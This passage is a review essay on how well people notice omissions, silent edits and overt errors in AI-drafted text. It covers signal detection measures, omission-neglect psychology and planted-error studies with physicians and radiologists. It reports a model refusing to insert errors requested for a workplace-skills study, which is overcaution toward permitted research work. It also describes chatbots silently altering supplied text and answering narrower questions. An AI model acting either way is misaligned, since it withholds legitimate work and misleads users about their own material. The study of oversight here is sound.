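# Whether people notice omissions and silent changes in AI output

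## What counts as a silent alteration, and how detection is measured

A silent alteration is a change, cut or narrowing in an AI model's output that isn't flagged anywhere in that output. Language models now draft medical notes, summarise meetings, correct prose and rewrite code, and often a person reads the result before anyone acts on it. A reader who doubts a false statement can look it up. A dropped warning or a changed figure gives the reader much less evidence of a problem, since the text reads as smoothly as a correct version would. Researchers have tested how often people notice, and the results conflict on the main question of whether people are worse at catching missing content than wrong content, or miss both about equally.

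Suppose a maintenance engineer has written this note:

> The pump passed its pressure test on 3 March. The inspector thinks the shaft seal may be worn. Fit a new seal before running the pump above 60 °C. New seals take two weeks to arrive.

The engineer gives the note to a chatbot on four occasions, and each time something goes wrong.

| Request | Output | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the note | "The pump passed its pressure and vibration tests on 3 March. The shaft seal may be worn. Fit a new one (two weeks' delivery) before running above 60 °C." | Overt error: the note mentions no vibration test |
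| Shorten the note | "The pump passed its pressure test on 3 March. The shaft seal may be worn, and new seals take two weeks to arrive." | Omission: the 60 °C limit is gone |
| Correct the punctuation only | "The pump passed its pressure test on 3 March. The inspector found that the shaft seal is worn. Fit a new seal before running the pump above 60 °C. New seals take two weeks to arrive." | Silent edit: a suspicion has become a finding |
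| Explain how to get the pump running at 75 °C by next week | "Fit a new shaft seal first. The inspector thinks the present one may be worn." | Scoped answer: the deadline has dropped out |

An *overt error* is a false or unsupported statement in the output, which a reader can point to and check. An *omission* is content that the task or the source called for and the output leaves out. A *silent edit* is an unrequested change to the wording, figures or meaning of text or code that the user supplied. A *scoped answer* addresses a narrower version of the request as if it were the whole request. The advice about the new seal is accurate, but an engineer who follows it will not discover for two weeks that the work could never have been done by next week.

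Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built a test set of medical notes with known facts removed, but they concede that a concise note can legitimately leave out things the patient said, so not every cut counts as an omission. The other categories also overlap. A silent edit, like an overt error, leaves words that a reader with the original can point to, and Fox and colleagues accordingly group altered content with added content. One alteration they found, which they call hardened uncertainty, turns "i think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. It appeared in reference notes written by clinicians, so it is not unique to machines.

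A form's layout can determine whether an error counts as wrong content or missing content. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of software that drafts medication histories from video, reports 36 entries with wrong content and 10 with missing content among 2,160. One of the 36 listed a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergy. If the software had left the field blank, the error would presumably have been counted as missing content, though a later reader would not learn of the allergy from the record in either case.

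### Overreliance, automation bias and two meanings of "omission error"

*Overreliance* is the acceptance of AI output that is wrong or incomplete. Incompleteness is a fairly new part of the definition. Microsoft's literature review, *Overreliance on AI*, covered only the acceptance of incorrect outputs. The company's later guidance for product teams, *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, expanded this to "incorrect or incomplete" outputs. Its examples of mistakes include missing information and correct responses that do not address what the user wanted, which are close to the scoped answer.

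Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. People also rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or effort. An engineer who distrusts the shortened note but forwards it anyway at the end of a shift has overrelied, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that.

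The opposite failure is underreliance, the rejection of sound output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. That definition suits a yes-or-no recommendation better than a draft. The pump summary without its temperature limit is mostly right, so the proper response is to add the limit rather than accept or reject the whole summary.

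*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (an article on hiring software), originally described automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In their definition, a person makes a commission error by following a wrong instruction from the machine, and an omission error by failing to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it.

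The term "omission error" can mislead, because researchers also use it when nothing was missing from what the person saw. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe from lists of medicines, each of which included one drug that was dangerous for the patient. With no software checking their work, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. That fell to 8% when the software correctly raised an alert and rose to 78% when it failed to raise one. Lyell and colleagues count all of these prescriptions as omission errors, although the dangerous drug was on the list in front of the student.

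In automation research, an "omission error" is a lapse by a person, while in work on AI-written documents, an omission is a gap in a text. The two can occur separately or together. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) uses both senses, first for content that note-taking software leaves out and then for psychologists who fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. Rates of "omission errors" from the two literatures are therefore not comparable.

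### Planting flaws and counting catches

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many flaws a draft contains, so nobody can calculate what share a reader caught. In a *planted-error study*, researchers insert a known number of flaws themselves and measure what share readers catch.

In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) measured detection using an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with twelve planted errors. The errors were false or misattributed citations, logical fallacies, and conclusions that the evidence did not support. At the end of a six-week writing experiment, 639 undergraduates read the report, marked the problems they found, and explained each one. A mark counted only if the explanation identified the planted fault, according to a key fixed beforehand. The researchers also recorded correct passages that students marked as wrong. The average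 student caught 54% of the errors, and students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to how many they caught (a correlation of 0.015).

Fan and Chang partly chose that 54% average through their test design, so it doesn't show what share of AI errors students catch in general. They tried the errors out on a small group first, aimed for catch rates between 20% and 80%, and planned to rewrite items that almost everyone or almost no one caught. This is sensible, because an item that everyone catches can't separate good reviewers from bad ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, made a similar adjustment when testing AI reviewers of psychology papers. The first set of planted errors was too easy, and making it harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Comparisons within one study are safer, but comparing omissions with overt errors is fair only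 if the two sets are about equally important and equally well hidden.

The twelve errors in Fan and Chang's study were all statements in the text, so their result concerns overt errors. Their method would have to change to test for omissions, because students cannot underline a missing sentence.

A note that a clinician wrote for the same consultation can be an unreliable answer key for scoring reviewers of medical notes. Fox and colleagues checked 98 such notes against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every one, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections they used. A reviewer scored against those notes would be marked wrong for some correct answers, so Fox and colleagues built their key from the transcripts. When tested on consultations with known contents, their procedure recovered 646 of 650 facts.

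Planting flaws for a study can be difficult. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) asked a model to include errors in its draft for a workplace skills test. It refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the plan, so they used code to insert the errors after the model had replied. Deleting a fact is even harder. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their corrected notes appeared in more than one place, and when they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A study that uses only clean, complete deletions is therefore testing a somewhat unusual kind of omission.

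A detection test also needs sound material, so that false positives can be measured. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for machine reviewers, uses four versions of each paper. It leaves one clean and divides a dozen planted errors among the other three, so that no copy has an implausible number of mistakes. Litvak put ten errors in each paper and acknowledges not measuring false positives.

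Researchers must also decide whether to give reviewers the *source document*, meaning the transcript, record, original text or code from which the model produced its output. Reviewers who have the original pump note can find all four flaws by comparing it with the shortened version. A shift manager who sees only the shortened version might still ask for the results of the vibration test, but has no particular reason to ask about 60 °C. Both set-ups occur in practice (a doctor signing a note just after the appointment, a patient reading a summary at home), and a catch rate measured in one cannot be used as the rate for the other.

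### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d'

The *catch rate* is the share of flawed items that a reviewer flags or corrects. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the same reviewer wrongly flags. A catch rate means little on its own, because a reviewer can reach 100% by flagging everything. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that scores only catches rewards suspicion, so they include true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

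Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

*d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 30% becomes about −0.52 and 5% becomes about −1.64. In this model, every item gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, and the reviewer flags an item when that impression exceeds a threshold. Flawed items produce stronger impressions on average, but the bell curves for flawed and sound items overlap. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the reviewer cannot tell flawed items from sound ones.

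In one clinical experiment, physicians caught roughly 30% of flawed drafts. If a reviewer with that catch rate also flags 5% of sound drafts, d' is −0.52 + 1.64, or about 1.1. If the reviewer flags 30% of sound drafts, d' is 0, which is no better than flagging drafts at random.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |
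| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |

A reviewer who catches 60% can be worse at telling good from bad than one who catches 30%. The last column gives the criterion, *c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)], which shows where the reviewer sets the threshold for flagging. A high value means the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative value means the reviewer flags readily. The threshold matters in experiments on AI assistance because, according to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a displayed recommendation can shift how much evidence a person demands before deciding. A warning banner that raises both catches and false alarms may have made readers quicker to flag without making them better at telling good from bad.

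Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, names automation bias as something overseers should know about. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against this bias could make people too suspicious, so that they overcorrect sound output, and that the law may give companies a reason to design systems that encourage such overcorrection.

A reviewer should flag drafts more readily when flaws are common. In Peh and colleagues' formula, the best threshold for flagging is the ratio of sound to flawed items, multiplied by the relative stakes of judging each kind correctly. If the stakes are equal and half the drafts are flawed, the reviewer should flag a draft whenever the evidence favours a flaw at all. If one draft in twenty is flawed, the evidence must be 19 times as likely with a flaw as without one, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Participants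 in an experiment with many errors therefore have good reason to flag more freely than they would at work.

Small samples can produce an infinite d'. A reviewer who catches four flaws out of four has a catch rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues use, adds half a catch to the count and one to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. If the same reviewer flags none of ten sound drafts, the corrected false-alarm rate is 0.5 out of 11 and d' is just under 3, the highest score possible on that test.

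Researchers studying omissions must also decide what counts as a sound item. For overt errors, it can be a true sentence that the reviewer leaves alone. A missing sentence has no such counterpart in the draft, so researchers must either score whole drafts, as Fox and colleagues do with clean notes, or go through the source fact by fact and test whether the reviewer can tell which facts the draft kept. A d' for sentences is not directly comparable with a d' for whole drafts.

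### Noticing, judging and correcting

A reviewer has to notice a flaw, judge that it matters and fix it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly separates detecting cues, interpreting them and intervening. Many studies record only one of these steps and treat it as a measure of all three.

Lyell and colleagues scored a miss whenever a student prescribed the dangerous drug. This measure could not distinguish a student who saw the danger but thought it tolerable from one who never saw it. They dealt with this by choosing drugs that the patient should avoid under all circumstances, which leaves little room for disagreement. Most real omissions are less clear-cut. When Fox and colleagues had two leading AI models grade the importance of the same details, agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose to 0.66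 with a written rubric, though that test also used a different pair of models and a larger set of details.

Some studies record errors and their severity separately. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians recorded the type of each error they found in an AI-drafted note, then rated from 0 to 5 the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Fan and Chang used a separate peer-review exercise to score students on identifying problems, explaining them and suggesting improvements. Students who had spent four rounds evaluating AI drafts explained problems better than students for whom the AI had done the evaluating or revising, but their lead in identifying problems was too small to be statistically reliable. They did catch more of the planted errors, but each catch required a written reason, so that measure partly depends on the ability to explain problems.

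Edits are an especially poor measure of what people notice. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), beginners revised AI-written descriptions of visual material for blind audiences. They fixed some problems, left others in the same description and added a few of their own. Most kept certain subtle errors, such as a circle placed around the wrong part of a neuron. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% corrected nearly all their AI-drafted notes, while 44% reported finding errors in only 10–30% of them. Much of that editing may well be stylistic. People can also notice a problem without making an edit. A log of edits would record a miss if an engineer noticed that the 60 °C limit was missing but sent the summary unchanged, assuming the shift manager already knew it.

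## Why missing content should be harder to notice: theory and older psychology

Omissions should be harder to catch than overt errors because a reader has to think of the missing item before they can look it up. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about machine reviewers in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

The argument is that a draft contains a fixed number of statements, so a reader can check them all by reading from start to finish, but an omission is not among them. To find one, the reader has to list what the draft should contain, from memory or from another document, and compare that list with the draft. The list has no definite end, so the reader can't tell when the search is complete.

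The two tasks can be written as probabilities:

*P(catching an omission) = P(the item comes to mind) × P(the reader then sees that it is absent)*

*P(catching an overt error) = P(the reader checks the statement) × P(the check exposes it)*

Suppose an engineer reading about a pump thinks of its temperature limit half the time, and then notices 90% of the time that it is missing. With these invented numbers, the engineer catches 45% of the omissions. An engineer who checks half the statements on a page and spots 90% of the false ones among them also catches 45% of the false statements. So omissions are harder to notice only if reading a statement prompts a check more reliably than reading about a pump prompts the thought of a temperature limit. Finding out whether it does takes evidence about people, not just logic.

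The argument is weaker when the second list comes from something other than memory. A source document can supply it if the reader checks each sentence of the source against the shortened version, though this is slow when the source is an hour of transcript. An engineer who instead looks for each sentence of the shortened pump note in the original will discover that the vibration test was invented, but can finish without reading the 60 °C limit that the note left out.

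A template with a blank box marked "allergies" makes an omission visible, but not if the software fills the box with "none known", as happened to the patient with the prawn allergy. Expertise also helps, because someone who has fitted dozens of shaft seals expects a temperature limit and may look for it. But the same person may know the limit so well that they don't notice it is missing. With a scoped answer, users can check for omissions against their own request. The engineer who typed "by next week" a minute ago should notice that the deadline is missing more easily than a cut in a colleague's report.

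### Fault trees with branches removed

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the best-known experiment on missing content, which dates from 1978. The three researchers showed college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the possible causes of a problem, for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

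Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. If they had kept the missing causes in mind, they would have added those causes' share to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated the test of one of the shortened trees with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average.

| Respondents | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Should have been | Part of the missing share that they moved |
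|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The instructions told students that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a general warning about incompleteness was evidently not enough. Removing large parts of the diagram also had little effect on how complete people thought it was. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. This is the most worrying result for readers of hazard summaries, because leaving out some hazards could make the overall danger seem smaller.

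Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, but the mechanics seem to have done a little better than that. On the same pruned tree, mechanics moved 41% of the missing share and students moved 16%, although groups of 13 and 16 mechanics are too small for a precise comparison. A follow-up, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

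It is less certain why people behave this way. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. The availability explanation is that the unlisted causes don't come to mind. The ambiguity explanation is that a person who thinks of a cause, such as a faulty spark plug, may be unsure which branch it belongs to and put it under one that is printed. The credibility explanation is that readers trust whoever drew the tree, since they might reasonably assume that an expert would have listed the main causes. Only availability matches the argument about the missing list. If credibility were the cause, the remedy would be to make readers trust the drafter less.

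The task also differs from reviewing a document. Nobody asked the students to name a missing branch, and a student could have noticed that the ignition system was missing but still guessed its share badly.

### Learning from what isn't there

Animals and people learn more slowly from the absence of a signal than from its presence, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, describes the standard human demonstration, which Newman and colleagues published in 1980. Participants saw cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and learned after each guess whether they were right. On average, they needed 17.8 cards to work out the rule when the good cards were those with a triangle, and 62.9 when the good cards were those without one.

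In many of the animal experiments, the screen was dark between trials and no food came, so presence may have been the better clue because any light made food more likely. *Addition versus deletion as a signal* (Hearst and Wolff, 1989) removed those gaps by having pigeons peck at a key that stayed green throughout. For some birds the appearance of a white square signalled food, and for others its disappearance did. In one condition, all seven birds trained on the appearance were responding almost entirely at the right times by the fourth day, compared with one of the seven trained on the disappearance. The difference persisted when a tone replaced the square.

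In people the effect is less dependable than the card experiment suggests. Rassin gave 82 undergraduates ten puzzles, five that depended on a symbol's presence and five on its absence. On average, they solved 2.93 of the presence puzzles and 2.52 of the absence puzzles. Two in five students showed the effect, two in five showed no difference, and one in five did better on the absence puzzles. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that all ten constellations in a puzzle were on one page, so students could compare them instead of having to remember earlier cards. A reviewer with the source document open can make a similar comparison.

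### Judging on half the information

Consumer researchers call people's insensitivity to what a description leaves out *omission neglect*. In an early experiment, people who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras rated one just as favourably and confidently after reading a few good points about it as after reading many. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) ran three further experiments to explain this, reported in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*.

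In one study, 171 undergraduates read four comments about a bicycle, drawn from a pool of eight, and then wrote down the features that matter most in a bicycle. On average, they listed 2.25 of the four features they had just read about and 1.23 of the four they hadn't. The description had partly set the standard they used to judge it. The 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no reliable difference.

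This suggests a second obstacle for reviewers, which is that if they read a summary before listing what it should contain, their list will lean towards what is already there. Another of the experiments supports this. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 98 business students read three good points about a car and then divide 100% of importance among its features. Students whose form listed only those three features, plus "all other attributes", gave the three 80.8% of the weight. Students whose form listed nine features gave the same three 34.7%, and they also rated the car lower, at 0.31 against 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4. Seeing an advertisement that praised a second car for different qualities had a similar but smaller effect.

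The most direct evidence about how missing information feels to the reader comes from a more recent paper, *The illusion of information adequacy* (2024). Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

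People with half the information considered it just as adequate as the control group did, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 on a 100-point scale, against 65). In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who had read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who had read only the arguments against. When Gehlbach and colleagues then showed some of these people the missing arguments, the overall split returned to about what it was in the control group, so people could use the missing content even though they hadn't noticed it was missing.

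Participants in all these studies had some reason to assume that the experimenter had told them what mattered, as people do in ordinary conversation. Chatbot users may make the same assumption, so this objection is weaker here than it would be against a theory of pure attention. A bigger limitation is that almost none of the studies measured how often people noticed that something was missing. They show that people fail to allow for gaps when they rate things or make decisions, which isn't quite the same as showing that they would overlook a gap if asked to find one.

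*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* found that people detect omissions more often when they are judging something near rather than distant, and when they are thinking in concrete terms. But noticing an omission may not be enough. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, point out that consumers who detect a gap often fill it with a guess and then feel better informed. An engineer who sees that the note gives no temperature limit might conclude that the pump doesn't have one.

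### Wrong content that people read straight past

All this suggests that omissions are harder to notice than wrong content, but it assumes that people catch wrong content, and other research shows that they often don't. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson described this *Moses illusion* in 1981. In their first experiment, people fell for such questions 52% of the time, though the figure comes from only four questions. When the researchers turned the questions into statements for people to verify, the rate was 26.5%. Asking for verification probably helped, although the mode of presentation changed too.

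These readers had the wrong word on the page and the right one in memory, which is everything the argument about omissions says a reader needs. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, likewise found that people overlooked many errors that contradicted what they knew. A common explanation is that readers compare a sentence with memory only loosely, and Moses is similar enough to Noah to go unnoticed. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, give another example, a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean. A silent edit that replaces a term with a closely related one should be harder to notice for the same reason.

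*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* reports that people noticed the Moses error more often when the type was hard to read, but also gave fewer correct answers to questions with nothing wrong in them. In signal detection terms, the hard-to-read type may have lowered their threshold for suspicion without making them better at telling good questions from bad.

People also miss changes to things they are looking at. Psychologists call this *change blindness*. In an experiment that Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin published in 1998, a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions, two men carrying a door walked between them, and a different stranger continued the conversation. Seven of 15 pedestrians noticed the switch. In laboratory versions, a photograph alternates with an altered copy, and a brief blank between the two makes even large changes hard to find. Without the blank, the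 flicker at the altered spot draws attention to the change.

A chatbot that returns a whole rewritten page gives the user no flicker either. But change blindness covers substitutions as well as removals, so it doesn't by itself suggest that omissions are harder to notice. The evidence for a difference comes from experiments comparing additions with deletions. Hearst and Wolff cite several in which people detected additions better "under many but not all experimental conditions".

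### Spreadsheets and cockpits

The task in spreadsheet research is closer to reviewing a draft, because readers look for planted mistakes in someone else's work. In Raymond Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. Groups of three found 83%, but only by pooling what their members had already found. Some types of error were much harder to find than others. Panko's review of the field, *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998), separates mechanical slips, faulty logic and omissions, and calls omissions especially dangerous because people so rarely detect them.

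That judgment relies on general research into human error, including studies of people checking their own work. In a 1984 study, Carl Martin Allwood recorded students thinking aloud as they solved statistics problems, and they noticed slips in calculation more readily than mistakes in choosing a method. People who leave something out of their own work may never have thought of it, so they may not think of it when they check either. Someone reviewing another person's draft doesn't start with that disadvantage. Also, any comparison between types within a set of eight errors depends on only a few items, one of which may have been unusually hard to spot.

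People might also check less in the first place when they have an automated aid. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Without the aid, students responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to watch for. With it, they responded to only 59% of the events that the aid failed to announce. They also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, even though instruments in front of them that they knew to be reliable showed otherwise. Mosier's group found that professional pilots made both kinds of error too.

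The instruments displayed all the events behind the 59%, so that figure isn't evidence about missing content. Students missed 41% of the events the aid didn't announce, and they did no better when it gave false advice, most of which they followed. The two kinds of event differed in other ways, so these figures don't show which kind of error is harder to catch. They do suggest that people who rely on a machine can accept its false advice as well as miss what it fails to announce.

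Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki later argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing an event doesn't prove an operator complacent. Someone who checks a reliable aid at a sensible rate will still miss some of its rare failures, so calling an operator complacent requires a standard for how often they should have checked. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey added in their review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that some people who follow a wrong recommendation have already looked at the readings that contradict it, so more checking wouldn't have prevented their mistake.

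### What studies of AI output can test

Two explanations of poor reviewing come out of this work. Readers may check what is on the page but fail to think of what isn't, which would make omissions harder to notice than visible errors. Or they may barely check at all, in which case the type of flaw would make little difference.

| Comparison | If the missing item doesn't come to mind | If readers barely check |
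|---|---|---|
| Omissions and overt errors of equal importance, no source document | Readers catch more of the overt errors | Readers miss both at similar rates |
| The same drafts with the source document | Omission catches rise the most, above all when readers work from source to draft | Little change, because few readers use it |
| A list of required items, shown before the draft | Readers catch more omissions of listed items, and perhaps fewer of unlisted ones | Little change unless the task forces readers to use the list |
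| Experts and novices, no source document | Experts' lead is largest on omissions | Experts' lead is small on both |

Under both explanations, readers can be satisfied with a defective draft, so satisfaction ratings can't show which is right. Silent edits are a better test because the altered words are on the page. If readers without the original miss the altered sentence "the shaft seal is worn" as often as they miss the omitted temperature limit, having the words in front of them hasn't helped much. If readers who have the original still accept the altered sentence, the problem is that they compare the two texts too loosely, and a list of required items won't fix that.

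## Experts reviewing AI drafts with planted flaws

Only one of the experiments on experts and AI drafts includes both omissions and overt errors of the kind that matter to a patient. In many American clinics, patients write to their doctor through an online patient portal, and software now drafts the reply. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts, publishing the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Fox and colleagues have since cited the experiment as evidence that people, unlike language models, miss both kinds of flaw about equally. It is too small to show that, but it leaves little doubt that doctors miss a lot of both.

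### Twenty doctors and four flawed replies

Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained a serious flaw. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

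Each flaw was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to a summary on epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The average physician missed 66.6% of the flawed replies, and only one physician fixed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

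Medical Economics gives an exact count for the ketoacidosis reply, which five of the 20 physicians flagged. At most seven can have caught each of the others, and since the average physician caught about a third of the flaws, the true counts must be close to seven. (Seven each would make the average miss rate 67.5%, slightly above the reported figure, so these counts are approximate.)

| Flaw in the reply | Type | Physicians who caught it |
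|---|---|---|
| Typo in a medicine's name | Overt error | About 7 of 20 |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Overt error | About 7 of 20 |
| No mention that the symptoms could be an urgent blood clot | Omission | About 7 of 20 |
| No mention that the child could have ketoacidosis | Omission | 5 of 20 |

Some of the misses look like rubber-stamping. Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed reply unchanged. But 13 to 15 missed each flaw, so between four and eight edited the reply and still left the flaw in. Rubber-stamping can therefore explain at most about two thirds of the misses, and possibly fewer, because a physician who changed nothing may still have read the reply carefully.

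Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance dropped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, the remaining flaws could become harder to catch as drafting tools become more accurate.

### How much four drafts can show

Fox and colleagues conclude from this experiment that human reviewers "miss omissions too, but not selectively". They call the comparison only indicative, because they ran no human test of their own and Biro's physicians had a different task.

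With two flawed replies of each type and 20 physicians, each catch rate rests on 40 judgments. The physicians caught about 14 of 40 overt errors (35%) and 12 of 40 omissions (30%). For two rates near 30%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

*1.96 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.20*

or 20 percentage points either way. The observed gap is five points, with omissions harder to catch, so the true gap could be as large as 25 points in that direction or 15 points in the other. Physicians who catch 45% of overt errors and only 20% of omissions would just about fit these results, and that would be a serious asymmetry.

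An experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 29 points or more. Detecting a ten-point gap, such as 35% against 25%, would take roughly 325 judgments of each type, so twenty physicians would each have to review about 16 omissions and 16 overt errors. If researchers kept Biro's mix of sound and flawed replies, each physician would have to read nearly 150 replies.

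These calculations treat every judgment as independent, although each physician made four of them. Accounting for this would narrow the margin of error if some physicians are more careful than others overall, because comparing how often the same physician catches omissions and overt errors removes that difference. It would widen the margin if some physicians are particularly good at catching one type of flaw.

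The small number of drafts is a bigger problem than the small number of physicians. If Biro and colleagues had replaced the blood-clot reply with one containing an omission that 15 of the 20 physicians noticed, the catch rate for omissions would have been 50%, and physicians would have seemed better at noticing missing content than wrong content. Recruiting more physicians to read the same four replies wouldn't make the result depend any less on which replies were chosen.

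The choice of flaws probably also made omissions look easier to catch. A physician can recognise outdated vaccination advice only by knowing the current advice. A physician who saw the typo might have left it alone because the patient would know which medicine it meant, and the study would have counted that as a miss because it scored edits. The ketoacidosis reply, however, came with a message describing the child's symptoms and contained a wrong explanation that the physician could disagree with. When a medical note leaves out a fact from a long transcript, the physician has no such prompts. Equal catch rates in this experiment therefore wouldn't imply equal rates for the omissions in medical notes that Fox and colleagues mainly study.

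### The claim that omissions are harder to catch

O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *For the record*, a review of note-taking software in dentistry and medicine. They write that omissions "may be particularly difficult to identify" because the reader has to recognise what is absent, citing four studies.

The cited work seems to measure mostly how often software makes mistakes, rather than how often people catch them. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, one of the four cited studies, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated appointments to five note-taking products and graded the notes against a list of key elements for each case. This measures what the products left out, but not how much of it a doctor reading the notes would have noticed. Fox and colleagues describe another of the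 four, by Kernberg and colleagues, as a similar audit. O'Kane and colleagues also take error rates from this literature, reporting that models invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. Their claim about how hard omissions are to notice therefore appears to rest on the plausible argument that an omission leaves nothing in the text for readers to point at, rather than on a measurement.

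Omissions could also seem harder to catch because there are more of them. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-drafted notes. If a batch of notes has 70 omissions and 30 overt errors, and a doctor catches 30% of each, the signed notes will still contain 49 omissions and 21 overt errors. From those counts, an auditor might wrongly conclude that the doctor is worse at catching omissions.

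Omissions may therefore cause much of the remaining harm to patients even if people notice them as often as other errors. But the harm also depends on what share of each kind of error is serious. In the studies that O'Kane and colleagues review, 44% of invented sentences could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them, compared with 16.7% of omissions.

### Twelve radiologists and 64 errors

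A study from China allows a better comparison, because each reader looked for a dozen omissions alongside other types of error. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in 50 emergency radiology reports and mixed them with 50 sound ones. People had written the reports, so this isn't a test of reviewing AI drafts. Twelve radiologists each read all 100: four seniors, four attendings (qualified specialists) and four residents (trainees). Adding up their individual results gives these catch rates:

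| Type of error | Number planted | Seniors | Attendings | Residents | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% | 62% |
| Wrong word inserted | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% | 63% |
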